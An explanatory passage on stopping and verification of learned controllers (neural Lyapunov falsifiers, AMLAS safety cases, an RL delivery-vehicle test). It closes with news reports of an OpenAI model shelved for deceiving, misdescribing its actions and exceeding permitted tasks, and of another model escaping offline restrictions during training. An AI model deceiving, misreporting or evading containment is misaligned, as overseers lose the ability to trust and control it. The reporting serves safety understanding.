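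This is negative only where x² is less than k. The learner starts with training states at −0.5 and 0.5 and chooses k = 1, which works for both. The falsifier finds a violation at x = 1.5, where x² is 2.25. The learner adds this state and raises k to 3, which works for all three. The falsifier then finds a violation at 1.9, where x² is 3.61, and the learner raises k to 5. Since x² can't exceed 4 in this region, the falsifier proves that no violation remains.

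A rule based only on the training states would have stopped training at k = 1, with no errors on those states. The system would then have diverged whenever it started more than 1 unit from the target.

The falsifier in *Neural Lyapunov Control* uses dReal, a program that solves systems of equations and inequalities to within a chosen tolerance. If dReal finds no violation, this proves that none exists, but a state it flags as a violation may only come close to violating the conditions. Such false alarms can prolong training but can't end it too soon. The loop may also never end, for example because no controller of the chosen form works, so it still needs a limit on time or iterations.

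In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the learner either adds the violating states to its training set or directly reduces the largest violation. *PolarNet* (2026) describes networks that keep V positive away from the target by design, so training doesn't have to enforce that condition.

Some methods that search for violations still stop part of their training on a plateau. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends the first of its two stages when fewer than 1% of samples violate the conditions and the collection of violating states hasn't grown for 100 iterations. This is a sensible time to move to the next stage, but it doesn't prove that the conditions hold, because the search may have missed some violations.

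The main obstacle to a full proof is the size of the system. The falsifier's problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the system grows. The pole-balancing task has four variables, so checking 100 values of each would take 100 million combinations. A humanoid with 21 joints has at least 42 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same check would take at least 10⁸⁴ combinations. Solvers can often rule out large regions at once instead of checking every point, but a method that works for a pendulum may still be hopeless for a humanoid.

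The proof also applies only to the equations that the developer gave the falsifier. Suppose the real system in the example moves at the rate 1.5x³ + u. With k = 5, it moves farther and farther from the target if it starts more than about 1.83 units away, although the proof covered every starting position up to 2 units away. A developer who can't be sure of the equations can ask the falsifier to check a whole range of them, but this adds variables to the search. They still need trials on the real machine to find out whether the range was wide enough.

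### What assurance guidance requires

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build one for a component that uses machine learning. It includes a plateau rule that ended training when the loss stayed within a small range for ten iterations. The rule is an example of a decision that developers should record and justify in a development log, not a test of whether the model is safe.

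That evidence comes from several later steps in AMLAS:

- The developers test each candidate model on data they did not use to create it.
- A sufficiently independent verification checks the chosen model against every safety requirement, with data that the developers have never seen. For more critical systems, the verifiers may need to belong to a different team or organisation.
- The developers install the model in the complete system and test it in realistic scenarios, on the real hardware where possible.
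- They repeat the deployment process for every update.

Keeping the verification data secret prevents the developers from fixing particular test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

This guidance is meant for supervised learning, which uses fixed sets of examples. Because a reinforcement learner generates its own data, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the three data sets with three plans, one each for training, internal testing and verification. In the training plan, developers have to explain how they will track progress and judge whether learning has converged.

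In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit obstacles in no more than 10% of missions. The developers planned to train it for 500 episodes and then use the learning curves to decide whether it was ready for testing, needed more training or needed a new design.

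| Test | Trials | Reached the destination | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification from random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification from positions near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the first two tests. When it started close to the obstacle, it missed the requirements for reaching the destination and for time in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The verification team found this problem by testing a situation that looked difficult, without using a trained predictor.

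In this example, a result of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is weak evidence that the vehicle's true success rate meets the 60% pass mark. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would score 60% or more in about 27% of such tests. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 60%, the developers would have needed about 626 successes, not 602. The result near the obstacle is also uncertain, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60% could easily score 57.6% in 250 trials.

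The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps, but the test results include only the average time across missions, which can hide missions that exceed the limit.

Imrie and colleagues also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, which they checked with the PRISM verification program. The model gave a success rate of 60.4%. In the paper, the formulas for success and collision are swapped. Taken literally, they would require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a misprint, but a verification program can't detect this kind of error. AMLAS requires a written justification that each formal property matches the safety requirement it represents.

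### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can also decide whether to release a model separately from when to stop training it, even without a simple measure of failure. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model meant to handle complex tasks with little human supervision, in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September because of its internal test results.

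*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits. A score that counted only completed tasks could therefore have risen while the behaviour that blocked the release got worse.

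The public evidence doesn't show how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations. Without the pass marks and the number of trials, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or judge how much of the difference might be noise.

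Comparison with the previous version is also a limited standard, because a new model could match its predecessor and still be less safe than the one before that. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests.

On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further safeguards.
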